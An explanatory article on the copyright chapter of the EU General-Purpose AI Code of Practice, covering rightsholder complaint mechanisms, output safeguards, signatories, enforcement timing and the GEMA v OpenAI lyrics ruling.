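# The EU AI Code of Practice on copyright: pledges on rightsholder complaints and infringing outputs

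## What the copyright chapter is and what signing it means

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary text that AI companies can use to show they meet duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and run inside many products, such as the models behind ChatGPT or the French company Mistral's assistant. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the final text on 10 July 2025. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

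Two measures in the copyright chapter directly concern rightsholders, meaning authors, performers, publishers, record producers and others who own copyright or a related right. A company that signs the chapter (a signatory) commits in Measure 1.4 to guard against outputs that infringe copyright, and in Measure 1.5 to give rightsholders a contact point and a way to lodge complaints.

The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, appointed the thirteen independent experts who led the drafting. According to the European Commission, the process began in July 2024, included three rounds of consultation and involved more than 1,400 participants, including AI companies, rightsholders, academics and member states.

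### The duty to have a copyright policy

The chapter exists because of Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act. In the European Commission's consolidated edition, this clause requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright and related rights". In particular, the policy must cover how the provider will find and respect rights reservations, or opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology if necessary.

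This is a duty to have a policy, which is narrower than a duty never to infringe. Copyright law already prohibited infringement. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but not from this one. The duty applies only to model providers. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that it does not directly bind those who compile datasets, such as LAION, or, generally, companies that build products on someone else's model.

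The opt-outs come from an older rule about text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of text, images or sound. A computer has to copy a work to analyse it, and copying a protected work requires the owner's permission unless the law makes an exception.

Article 4 of Directive 2019/790, the EU's copyright directive, contains the relevant exception, which covers text and data mining. Member states must allow people to copy works for mining, and to keep the copies for as long as the mining requires, if they have lawful access to the works and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner". For material on the open web, that means something like a machine-readable notice. The exception applies whatever the miner's purpose, and Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that this includes commercial mining.

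Rightsholders have to act if they want to keep their work out of AI training. A newspaper, for example, can list the AI companies' crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) in its robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner sets out what automated visitors may fetch. A developer who still wants to use the articles then needs a licence. If the newspaper does nothing, the exception applies and the developer may mine whatever it can lawfully access.

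Article 4 covers copies made for text and data mining, but it has no rule on what a finished model may later output. As Article 4 is worded, an author who never opted out has lost only the power to object to the mining.

### The five measures

The copyright chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, contains one commitment, under which signatories will draw up a copyright policy, keep it up to date and carry it out. Five measures set out what this involves.

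- Measure 1.1: Signatories set out the policy in a single document and assign responsibility for it within the company, though publishing a summary is optional.
- Measure 1.2: When they crawl the web for training data, they do not get round paywalls or other technical barriers, and they leave out websites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent infringers on a commercial scale.
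- Measure 1.3: Their crawlers obey robots.txt and other established machine-readable forms of rights reservation.
- Measure 1.4: They adopt "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing manner, and they forbid infringing uses of the model in their terms or, for open-source models, warn against them in the documentation.
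- Measure 1.5: They name a contact point for rightsholders and set up an electronic channel for complaints that they have broken the commitments in the chapter.

Measures 1.2 and 1.3 apply only where the signatory crawls the web itself or has someone do so on its behalf. If it trains on material that third parties had already scraped, Measure 1.3 leaves the matter to ordinary copyright law. Only Measure 1.4 covers a model's outputs, and a rightsholder can start a procedure only under Measure 1.5. Signatories don't have to publish even a summary of their copyright policy, so a rightsholder may have to complain about a breach of a document that nobody outside the company has seen.

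Where a commitment calls for proportionate steps, those steps depend on the provider's size, according to the recitals (the numbered statements of purpose that open the chapter). A start-up may therefore do less than Google.

### The legal effect of a signature

The European Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations". Under Article 53(4) of the AI Act, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they meet their duties, until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is an official technical standard for the same purpose. A provider that follows such a standard will be legally presumed to comply with the Act, but the article does not extend this presumption to providers that follow a code.

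A code must also first pass an assessment of its adequacy by the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission and the Board endorsed this one on 1 August 2025. Article 56 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also provides for the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, giving it "general validity" across the Union. The Commission refers only to the finding of adequacy when it describes the Code's status.

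The main benefit of signing is an easier relationship with the company's supervisor, the European Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* on signing explains that for signatories the Commission will concentrate on whether they adhere to the Code. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures and explain why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's, and it can expect more requests for information. Signing has a further benefit under Article 101, in the Commission's edition of the Act, which requires the Commission to take into account a provider's commitments under a code when it sets a fine.

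A company may also leave out a chapter, but it then loses the benefit of signing for the duties that chapter covers. It may withdraw its signature at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and if the text changes, signatories can decide whether to sign the new version.

Under the chapter's first recital, adhering to the Code "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". The second recital leaves the interpretation of that law to national courts and ultimately to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The chapter also warns signatories that they must check their measures against each member state's copyright rules before copying anything there, and that they risk liability if they do not. Recital 108 of the AI Act keeps the AI Office out of individual copyright disputes. The Office is to monitor whether a provider has fulfilled its duty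 to have a copyright policy, without a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data.

### Pledge, AI Act and copyright: an example

Suppose a lyricist in Vienna finds that a chatbot will print the full lyrics of one of her songs for anyone who asks. The company behind the model has signed the Code and runs a filter that catches most song lyrics but missed hers. She sends a well-documented complaint through the company's online form and hears nothing for six months.

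Whether the company kept its pledge depends on Measures 1.4 and 1.5. The filter may well count as an appropriate and proportionate safeguard, even though it didn't work in her case. Six months without a response is much harder to reconcile with the promise to act on complaints within a reasonable time. The AI Office monitors compliance.

Whether the company complied with the AI Act depends on whether it had a copyright policy and put it in place. One neglected complaint is probably weak evidence that it did not. Because the Code is only one way of demonstrating compliance, it seems a signatory that breaks a measure could still try to show by other means that it meets Article 53. The Commission decides, and it can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

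An Austrian court decides whether the company infringed the lyricist's copyright, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what EU law means. Signing the code is not a defence. Even if the company had blocked the lyrics the day after she wrote, and so kept its pledge under Measure 1.5, it might still owe her money for the copies it had already made.

A signatory that has not named a contact point has broken Measure 1.5, even if its model has never reproduced anyone's work. If the company had never signed, the lyricist would have no pledge to invoke, but the AI Act and copyright law would apply to the company in the same way.

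### Who has signed

On 1 August 2025, the European Commission released its first list of signatories, which had some 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM (Kroet, 2025). The Commission's list had 28 names on 17 April 2026 and 21 on 1 August 2026, the day before its enforcement powers took effect.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still listed those 21 signatories on 9 September 2026. The best known are OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Dweve, Domyn, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Since April, AI Studio Delta had joined and eight small organisations had left the list (Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and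 Virtuo Turing). The Commission gives no reason for the departures. The organisations may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have concluded that they do not provide general-purpose models. The change makes little practical difference to rightsholders, because all the large developers that had signed by April remained.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is one of two large developers that have made neither of the pledges to rightsholders. It announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, a refusal that Khayat, a lawyer at the French firm UGGC Avocats, describes as categorical. It had still not signed in September 2026. A European Commission announcement does list Meta as a signatory of another EU code, on the labelling of AI-generated content, but that code is unrelated to Measures 1.4 and 1.5.

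xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the chapter on safety and security. That was also unchanged in September 2026. The Commission says xAI will have to demonstrate compliance with its copyright duty by "alternative adequate means". It lists no partial signatures among the other 21, so they all count as signatories of the copyright chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

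### The timetable and the lenient first year

The duty to have a copyright policy took effect on 2 August 2025, just over three weeks after the Code came out. The Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

The European Commission promised signatories leniency for that first year. If they did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would not regard them as having broken the Code and would not "reproach them for violating the AI Act". It would assume good faith and work with them towards full compliance. The Commission is slightly more guarded in its FAQ on signing, where it says the AI Office "will not necessarily" find that such a company has broken its commitments.

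The promise spared signatories only official criticism, because the Commission could not yet fine any provider under these rules, whether or not it had signed. For rightsholders, it meant that a company could sign in August 2025, go months without building a complaint form, and still be in good standing with the AI Office. The promise did not affect copyright law, so the Viennese lyricist could have sued in September 2025 as easily as a year later.

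Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August.

If a model was on the market before 2 August 2025, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. The amendments to the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2026 changed other parts of the same provision but not this date, as the text of *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows. If the lyricist's words came out of a model released in the spring of 2025, the Act may not yet require the company to have a copyright policy for it. It is less clear whether the company's pledge already applies to that model, because Measure 1.1 covers all the general-purpose models that a signatory places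 on the Union market, and the chapter has no exemption for old ones.

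## The contact point and complaint mechanism

The Viennese lyricist's complaint would fall under Measure 1.5. The first of its two paragraphs covers the contact point, whose details must be easy to find. The second covers complaints and sets more conditions.

### Who may complain, and about what

A complaint may come from an "affected" rightsholder or an authorised representative. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, representatives expressly include collective management organisations, such as the German music society GEMA, which license and enforce rights for many rightsholders. The chapter doesn't define "affected". A publisher whose site a crawler visited surely qualifies, and a campaign group with no mandate from any author probably doesn't. It is less clear whether an illustrator qualifies if she only suspects that a company trained a model on her drawings.

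A complaint under Measure 1.5 has to concern a breach of the chapter's commitments. A rightsholder can complain that a company's crawler ignored their robots.txt file, for example, because obeying robots.txt is a commitment under Measure 1.3. An allegation that the company used a book without permission does not in itself qualify, even if it is true and a court would award damages for it.

Quite a few grievances fall outside the complaint mechanism. The AI Act separately requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, so a complaint that the summary is too vague has to be made elsewhere. Parts of the chapter also only encourage signatories to act. For example, it encourages those that run a search engine to make sure that opting out of AI training doesn't directly harm a site's place in the search index. A newspaper that drops out of the search results after opting out therefore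 can't claim that the signatory broke a commitment.

Complaints must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", a phrase the chapter also leaves undefined. Presumably a rightsholder should name the commitment, the work or website and the date, and attach evidence. "Adequately" suggests enough evidence for the company to investigate, which is less than a court would require.

### What the company owes in return

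The company promises to act on complaints "in a diligent, non-arbitrary manner and within a reasonable time". It may decline to act only if a complaint is manifestly unfounded or it has already responded to an identical one from the same rightsholder. "Manifestly" ought to mean that the company can't dismiss a complaint just because it expects to disagree with it. If forty novelists send the same letter, the company must deal with all forty complaints, though it could presumably give each the same answer.

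The Copyright Clearance Center, an American licensing body, reads the measure as entitling rightsholders to "a timely and non-arbitrary response". This goes a little further than the wording, in which companies promise to act on complaints but don't expressly promise to tell the rightsholder what happened. Still, the exception for complaints to which the company has "already responded" suggests the drafters expected a reply.

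The measure sets no deadline and does not require companies to give reasons, so a company could simply reply that it looked into the complaint and found no breach. A rightsholder who gets that answer cannot appeal, either within the company or to anyone else. The European Commission's complaints channel is for downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model. Even if the company agrees that it broke a commitment, the measure does not require it to delete the copies, retrain the model or pay compensation. The company also does not have to publish how many complaints it receives, which makes it very hard for outsiders to judge whether it handles them diligently.

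The Code's wording on handling complaints is nearly the same as the wording on notices of illegal content in the Digital Services Act, an earlier EU law on online platforms. But the Act also requires most platforms to give reasons for removing material, offer an internal appeal and publish regular reports, which the Code does not.

Measure 1.5 makes no express allowance for small companies. The recital that adjusts commitments to a company's size applies to those that call for proportionate measures, and Measure 1.5 doesn't use the word "proportionate". A start-up with no legal department would have to argue that a "reasonable time" is longer for a company like itself.

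Rightsholders can sue without complaining first. Those who do complain should probably not wait too long for an answer, because the measure does not suspend the time limits for going to court.

### A publisher's complaint

Suppose a regional newspaper in Ghent has used its robots.txt file to bar a signatory's training crawler since January 2026. In March, its web administrator finds from the server logs that the crawler still fetched four thousand articles over a weekend.

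The company breaks its commitment if its training crawler fetches the newspaper's articles against the robots.txt file, whatever it does with the copies afterwards. The newspaper therefore doesn't have to prove that its articles ended up in a training set, which helps because it can't inspect the training data. It already has the main evidence in its log entries and a dated copy of its robots.txt file.

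Showing whose crawler it was and what it was for is harder, and the newspaper depends on the company for that information. Under Measure 1.3, signatories also commit to publish information about their crawlers and how they handle opt-outs, and to let rightsholders sign up for automatic notice of changes. The AI Office went over this commitment with signatories at a meeting on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

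Mistral AI's *Mistral crawlers* is a page of this kind. It describes three crawlers, of which only MistralAI-Training gathers material for training. MistralAI-User opens pages when someone asks Mistral's assistant a question, and MistralAI-Index builds a search index. If Mistral's description is accurate, a visit from MistralAI-User in the newspaper's logs would not be evidence of crawling for training.

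A crawler's name is also weak evidence, because any program can use the name MistralAI-Training. The network addresses behind the requests are harder to fake. Mistral's page has entries for the published addresses of its user and index crawlers, but only an identifying string for its training crawler. A publisher who wanted to rule out an impostor would have to ask Mistral.

Sometimes the crawler in the server logs belongs to another company. The newspaper then has a complaint only if that crawler was working on the signatory's behalf, which the logs can't show. The newspaper's complaint would also be weak if the crawler had found its articles on a partner's website that had no opt-out. The signatory also did not breach its pledges if the visits happened before it signed the Code.

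### A songwriter's complaint

The lyricist in Vienna can collect excellent evidence of what the chatbot did by saving her prompt, the answer, the date and the name of the model, and comparing the lyrics in the answer with her own. But she would struggle to show a breach of Measure 1.4, since missing one song doesn't make a filter inadequate.

To make a breach plausible, she needs to show a pattern. She could ask for the lyrics on different days and with different wording, then try songs by other people. If the chatbot prints the lyrics to thirty songs out of forty, it is hard to believe that the safeguards are appropriate. A collective management organisation, which has a large catalogue and paid staff, is much better placed to run such a test than a single songwriter.

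She also has to connect the output to the training data, because Measure 1.4 is about outputs that reproduce training content. She can't look up whether the training data included her lyrics, but three verses printed word for word are good circumstantial evidence, since a model is very unlikely to produce them by chance. However, many chatbots can search the web, and this one may have copied the lyrics from a web page, so she should repeat the test with web search switched off if the product allows it.

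Since companies don't have to publish even a summary of their copyright policy, a rightsholder may have to argue that the safeguards are inadequate without knowing what they are. It would be sensible to read "adequately substantiated" as requiring only information that an outsider can find. The chapter doesn't settle this, and the company she is complaining about is the first to judge whether she has supplied enough.

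The rightsholder can read the company's terms to check for the required ban on infringing uses. If the chatbot belongs to a firm that licenses the model from a signatory, the signatory's commitment still applies, so she can complain to the signatory once she knows who it is.

### How the wording changed

The contact point was in the Code by the second draft, which the Commission circulated in December 2024. *Second draft of AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the Network of European Museum Organisations (NEMO), lists a contact person for rightsholders among the new obligations. The draft also proposed key performance indicators for monitoring the copyright measures. The final chapter has no such indicators, which might have given the public some figures on complaints.

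The mechanism became Measure I.2.6 in the third draft, from March 2025. The introductory note in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already limited complaints to breaches of the signatory's copyright commitments. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) overlooked this limit and told its readers that rightsholders would be able to complain "about copyright infringements". It added that signatories could refuse to process unfounded or excessive complaints. In Sweden, Rättighetsalliansen's *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* objected that the new version restricted the ability to complain and lowered the requirements for AI companies generally.

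Later that month a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders rejected the draft outright, as Fortune (2025) reported on 28 March. Their *Joint statement on the third draft*, published by the scientific publishers' association STM, called the complaints process "an empty gesture rather than a meaningful enforcement tool" because rightsholders could complain only about breaches of the Code and the draft contained nothing on what companies should do to resolve a complaint. They also protested that companies would not have to disclose whether or how they respected opt-outs.

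The final text partly meets the objection about resolving complaints. Companies now promise to act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, although they remain free to decide what acting involves. They can now refuse a complaint as unfounded only if it is "manifestly" unfounded, and they can no longer refuse complaints for being "excessive". The second change could matter a good deal to a body like GEMA, which might have hundreds of complaints to file.

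The coalition won no change to the scope of complaints, which still concern only the Code. It did better on disclosure, since the final Measure 1.3 includes the commitment to publish information about crawlers and opt-outs. That commitment may well be more useful to the newspaper in Ghent than any of the changes to the complaint procedure.

Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* describes "notable gains" over the earlier versions. STM's *AI Act implementation package* is more critical, but it assesses the Code as a package with the Commission's guidelines for providers and its template for training-data summaries. It concludes that the results "lack ambition" and don't fully reflect the concerns rightsholders had raised, and it calls the way the documents were drawn up "often untransparent".

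### The industry's objection

CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, thought the changes went too far. In *AI Act* (2025), a statement issued the day the final Code came out, it said that the copyright section had "worsened". It listed complaint handling first among the "new disproportionate measures outside the Act's remit", which in its view created additional legal uncertainty.

The point about the Act's remit has some merit, since Article 53(1)(c) requires a copyright policy and doesn't mention complaints. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also states in its opening objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so the AI Office could still question a signatory that handles complaints perfectly.

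But the Act does require the copyright policy to identify and respect opt-outs, and a company needs a way to learn when its crawler has missed one. Website operators can report this because their server logs record the crawler's visits. A company that finds complaint handling excessive can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta has.

CCIA Europe gave no figures for the cost. The number of potential complainants is enormous, because anyone with a blog and a robots.txt file could be a rightsholder. But the duty has no deadline, required remedy or reporting, so it seems unlikely to be very onerous, at least for a company that can afford to train a large model.

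### The channels that companies have set up

Rightsholders can use OpenAI's form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, to complain that the company is not complying with the copyright chapter. The same form takes requests for technical documentation about its models. On a help page, *EU AI Act*, OpenAI directs people to the form and promises to acknowledge and review reports and "consider how your feedback may help us improve our processes". This does not sound like a promise to act on complaints, though OpenAI's pledge under the Code applies whatever the help page says. Another version of the page, apparently an older one, gives only OpenAI's email address for general inquiries about the Act.

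OpenAI takes claims of infringement through a separate form, *Copyright disputes*. Anyone who submits it must declare under penalty of perjury that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner. OpenAI warns that it may pass their details to "the person who posted the content", so the form seems designed for material that users post rather than text that a model generates. The lyricist could reasonably submit both forms, one about the safeguards and one about her song.

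Google's channel is harder to find. It is in the last answer of Google's *Frequently asked copyright questions*, after five questions that mostly concern takedown notices and permissions. The answer links to a web form for concerns about the company's compliance with the Code's copyright commitment, and directs requests to remove specific AI-generated content to a different form. Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* page also links to the complaint mechanism, but that page is for regulators and downstream providers, so a songwriter would have little reason to open it.

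A search found no dedicated channel for Anthropic, Mistral, Microsoft or Amazon. Anthropic's *Privacy and legal* lists 27 help articles, none with a title that refers to copyright complaints under the Code. Its *Designated point of contact for users in the EU* describes a contact point set up for the Digital Services Act. The closest match is Anthropic's *I think a user is infringing my copyright or other intellectual property*, which explains how to send an infringement notice and asks where on the platform the material is. That process suits a claim against a user, but does not fit well with a claim that Anthropic's own crawler ignored an opt-out.

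Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* likewise invites reports of content or activity that breaks its rules for using Mistral's products. Microsoft's *Innovate with AI while complying with the EU AI Act* is written mainly for customers and gives rightsholders no way to submit a complaint.

| Company | Channel for complaints under the Code | Scope | Ease of finding | Promised response time | Published outcomes |
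|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Online form | Breaches of the copyright chapter; also documentation requests | Linked from a help page on the AI Act | None stated; promises to acknowledge and review | None found |
| Google | Online form | Concerns about the copyright commitment; not removal of specific outputs | Last item in a general copyright FAQ | None stated in the FAQ | None found |
| Microsoft | None found | – | – | – | None found |
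| Anthropic | None found; general infringement notice by form or post | General notice covers infringement by users | General notice is in the help centre | None stated for the general notice | None found |
| Mistral AI | None found; general reports through the help centre or by email | General reports cover breaches of the usage policy | General route is in the usage policy | "Promptly", for general reports | None found |
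| Amazon | None found | – | – | – | None found |

A company may have a complaint channel that is hard to find, or it may accept these complaints at a general legal address. Either would provide some mechanism, but a rightsholder could fairly question whether the information about it is "easily accessible", as Measure 1.5 requires.

There is no known public account of a complaint under Measure 1.5 or of how a company handled one. Companies are not required to publish the complaints they receive, and a rightsholder with strong evidence may prefer to save it for a lawsuit.

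## Safeguards against infringing outputs

Measure 1.4 combines technical safeguards with a ban on infringing uses. A company can impose the ban by adding one sentence to its terms of use, so the measure's value to rightsholders depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

### What the measure requires

Signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from reproducing protected training content "in an infringing manner". Each company chooses whether to apply these safeguards to the training data, the model or the software around it. The promise covers only the reproduction of training content, so it doesn't apply if a chatbot writes a new ballad in the style of a famous singer. Copyright law probably doesn't apply either, because it does not protect style.

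The words "in an infringing manner" narrow the promise further. A model that recites Goethe reproduces its training content without infringing copyright, and one that quotes two sentences of a recent novel while discussing it probably doesn't infringe either. Signatories therefore have to design safeguards against infringement, a legal category that software can't detect directly.

The measure does not set a test that a model must pass, a length of copied text that counts as too much, or an acceptable failure rate, and it does not require companies to report results. One company could block copying of nine songs out of ten and another only five, and both could call their safeguards appropriate. Measure 1.3 is far more specific about crawlers, since it names the robots.txt standard they must follow.

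Companies that release open-source models have to warn users about infringing uses rather than prohibit them, because a free and open-source licence can't restrict what people do with the model. They must still have technical safeguards.

Even some critics of the Code support the basic aim of these safeguards. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, called the third draft unnecessarily restrictive on copyright but agreed that models should not directly reproduce protected text, music or video when users ask for it.

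### From the model to its output

The code's approach to outputs changed in every round of drafting. The first draft, from November 2024, would have had signatories take "reasonable downstream copyright measures". It encouraged them to supply models only to firms that promised to prevent repeated output "identical or recognisably similar to protected works".

COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, objected that similar output is not always infringing. Its *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* gives quotation, parody and some teaching and research as examples of lawful uses. The association also argued that having a chatbot make a close copy purely for private reading infringes nobody's rights.

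Under the second draft, signatories would no longer have to impose conditions on their customers. They would instead make "best efforts" to prevent overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it repeats the data instead of generalising from it. In *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), COMMUNIA preferred this to filters but still wanted the measure deleted, arguing that Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act is about infringement at the input stage. That reading seems too narrow, since the article requires a policy on EU copyright law as a whole.

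In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) presented the third draft as simpler and clearer. The draft replaced overfitting with memorisation, meaning a model's retention of training content in a form it can reproduce. Signatories would make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk that a model memorised protected content "to the extent that it repeatedly produces copyright-infringing outputs". In *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), COMMUNIA welcomed the change because the text no longer treated similarity as the problem.

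The final version then dropped the term "memorisation". According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the chair told participants that it was a technical term with no legal definition. Other changes favoured rightsholders. Signatories must now put safeguards in place, whereas before they only had to make efforts to do so. The final version also drops the word "repeatedly", so a company can't argue that the measure ignores occasional copying.

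Under the final text, a signatory no longer has to do anything about what its model has memorised, as long as the model doesn't reproduce it. This matters to COMMUNIA, which had distinguished since the first draft between changing a model and filtering its outputs. A developer changes a model before anyone uses it, whereas a filter responds to a particular user's request and may block something that user has a right to do. The final text doesn't require filters, but a signatory can now rely on one, which it could hardly have done under a duty to limit memorisation.

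A filter very likely counts under this measure, because the measure's stated purpose is to reduce infringing output from the finished AI system. The wording is slightly unclear on this point, since a filter stops the user from seeing the text but doesn't prevent the model from generating it.

### How the safeguards work

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. It usually retains little of a paragraph that appears only once among trillions of words, but it can learn to reproduce the chorus of a hit song, which may appear thousands of times.

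Removing duplicates from the training data is therefore an obvious first step. Software splits each document into short, overlapping strings of words, looks for documents that share most of their strings, and keeps one copy. This works well when fifty websites have posted a novel in full, but less well when thousands of reviews and fan pages quote it a paragraph at a time, because those pages share too little text to be matched as duplicates.

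Developers can limit how many times a model is trained on the same text. They can also leave some words out of the prediction task, so that the model is never trained to predict a passage from start to finish. Both methods may also reduce the model's recall of useful information, such as dates and the wording of statutes.

Before release, testers can give the model the opening lines of known works and measure how much of the rest it reproduces word for word. Testing doesn't prevent infringing outputs by itself, but it helps the company decide whether to revisit the training data or add other protections. The result depends heavily on which works the testers pick, since a model that reproduces little from a sample of recent novels may still reproduce Christmas songs in full.

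Developers can also train a model to refuse requests for copyrighted text, such as the full lyrics of a song. This works only if the model recognises such requests, and the model will sometimes refuse requests for text that is no longer protected, such as a poem that has been out of copyright for a century.

The last stage is a filter that compares the model's answer with an index of protected texts before the user sees it. If the index contains only the catalogues of large music publishers, the filter won't help the lyricist in Vienna. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) points out that copyright databases are incomplete and fragmented between countries, and that automated systems struggle to tell protected text from legitimate quotation. The paper discusses filters for training data, but output filters have the same difficulties.

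### Illustration: a twenty-word filter

Suppose a company's filter blocks any answer that shares 20 or more consecutive words with a text in its index. The table shows how the filter would treat three invented answers.

| Answer | Longest shared run | What the filter does | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full lyrics of a recent song (180 words) after a 20-word introduction | 180 words | Blocks it | Infringing without a licence, so the filter is right |
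| A 400-word essay on a novel, quoting one 32-word sentence and naming the author | 32 words | Blocks it | Lawful quotation, so the filter is wrong |
| A 300-word retelling of one page of the novel, with the same images in the same order but a word changed every few words | 6 words | Lets it through | Quite possibly infringing, so the filter misses it |

The company could raise the limit to 40 words, which would let the essay through but also a 35-word poem copied in full. Lowering the limit would catch the poem but block many more quotations. EU law does not offer a safe number either. In its 2009 *Infopaq* judgment, the Court of Justice held that even an eleven-word extract can be protected if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation.

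The company could instead block answers in which more than half the words match. This filter would correctly block the first answer, which is 90% lyrics, and allow the second, where the quotation is only 8% of the text. But it would miss a 120-word verse in a 1,000-word answer, because the verse is only 12% of the text.

The paraphrase gets past all these versions, because they look for identical words. Software that compared meaning would catch more paraphrases but also tend to block plot summaries, which are usually lawful. An output filter can therefore catch plain copying fairly well and still often miss infringing text or block lawful text, which may be one reason the drafters set no threshold.

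### Models that anyone can download

A filter is a separate program that runs on the provider's servers. When a provider publishes a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the filter, and the provider can't install one on their machines.

When a signatory publishes a model's weights, downloaded copies keep the effects of safeguards applied to the data and during training. They also keep trained refusals, although whoever downloads the model may weaken the refusals by training it further. The signatory therefore has to do most of its work on safeguards before release, and it can't correct copies already in circulation.

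This particularly affects Mistral, which published the weights of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, on 29 October 2026 (Lausson, 2026, *Mistral Large 4 est disponible en poids ouverts*). A filter in Mistral's own assistant would not stop a downloaded copy from reproducing a songwriter's lyrics. Mistral could argue that "proportionate" safeguards have to be less demanding for open-weight models because it cannot use some methods on them. A rightsholder could reply that any company giving up its filter should take more care over the training data.

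### What companies disclose

Providers must describe their data filtering in the technical documentation that the AI Act requires, but Kyrychenko and colleagues note that this arrangement relies on trust. In their account, the AI Office would verify the filtering only after someone had reported or detected an infringement.

Mistral discloses particularly little about its data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* scores it zero for disclosing how it acquires training data and quotes its statement that "we do not communicate on our training datasets". A rightsholder therefore can't check whether Mistral removed duplicate copies of a book.

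### What an infringing output proves

One infringing output, such as the Viennese lyricist's song, doesn't by itself prove a breach of the pledge, but the circumstances matter a great deal. If a researcher spends a week getting a model to reproduce an obscure poem, the result is very little evidence of whether the company kept its pledge. A company whose model prints a number-one hit for anyone who asks either didn't run the most obvious test or ignored the result.

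A clean record doesn't prove compliance either, since a company with no safeguards at all might simply not have been caught.

### The lyrics case in Munich

GEMA won against OpenAI in the leading European case on memorised text. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos", "Männer" and "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*. GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them verbatim in response to simple requests.

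On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court Munich I upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages against two OpenAI companies, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). It dismissed a further claim that OpenAI had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

The court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* summarises the result as a ban on both storing the lyrics in the model and reproducing them in its output. The court also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs. Its reasoning, reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, was that the prompts were simple and that OpenAI ran the models and was responsible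 for their design and for what they had memorised.

Measure 1.4 seems to require less than the ruling does. A company with a perfect output filter would satisfy the measure, but on the Munich court's reasoning it would still infringe if the lyrics remained in the model. Banning infringing uses also gives the company little protection if it is responsible for whatever its model produces in answer to a simple question.

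The case is not evidence that OpenAI broke its pledge, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024, and GEMA sued in 2024, all before the Code existed. The judgment isn't final, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists it as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

The Court of Justice may settle part of the dispute first. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges referred to a pending Hungarian case, C-250/25. The Hungarian court has asked whether training a chatbot on press articles involves reproducing them and whether the exception for text and data mining applies. In a report for the French National Assembly, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, Maurel (2026) expected that a decision could come in early 2027.

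### The Mediapart investigation

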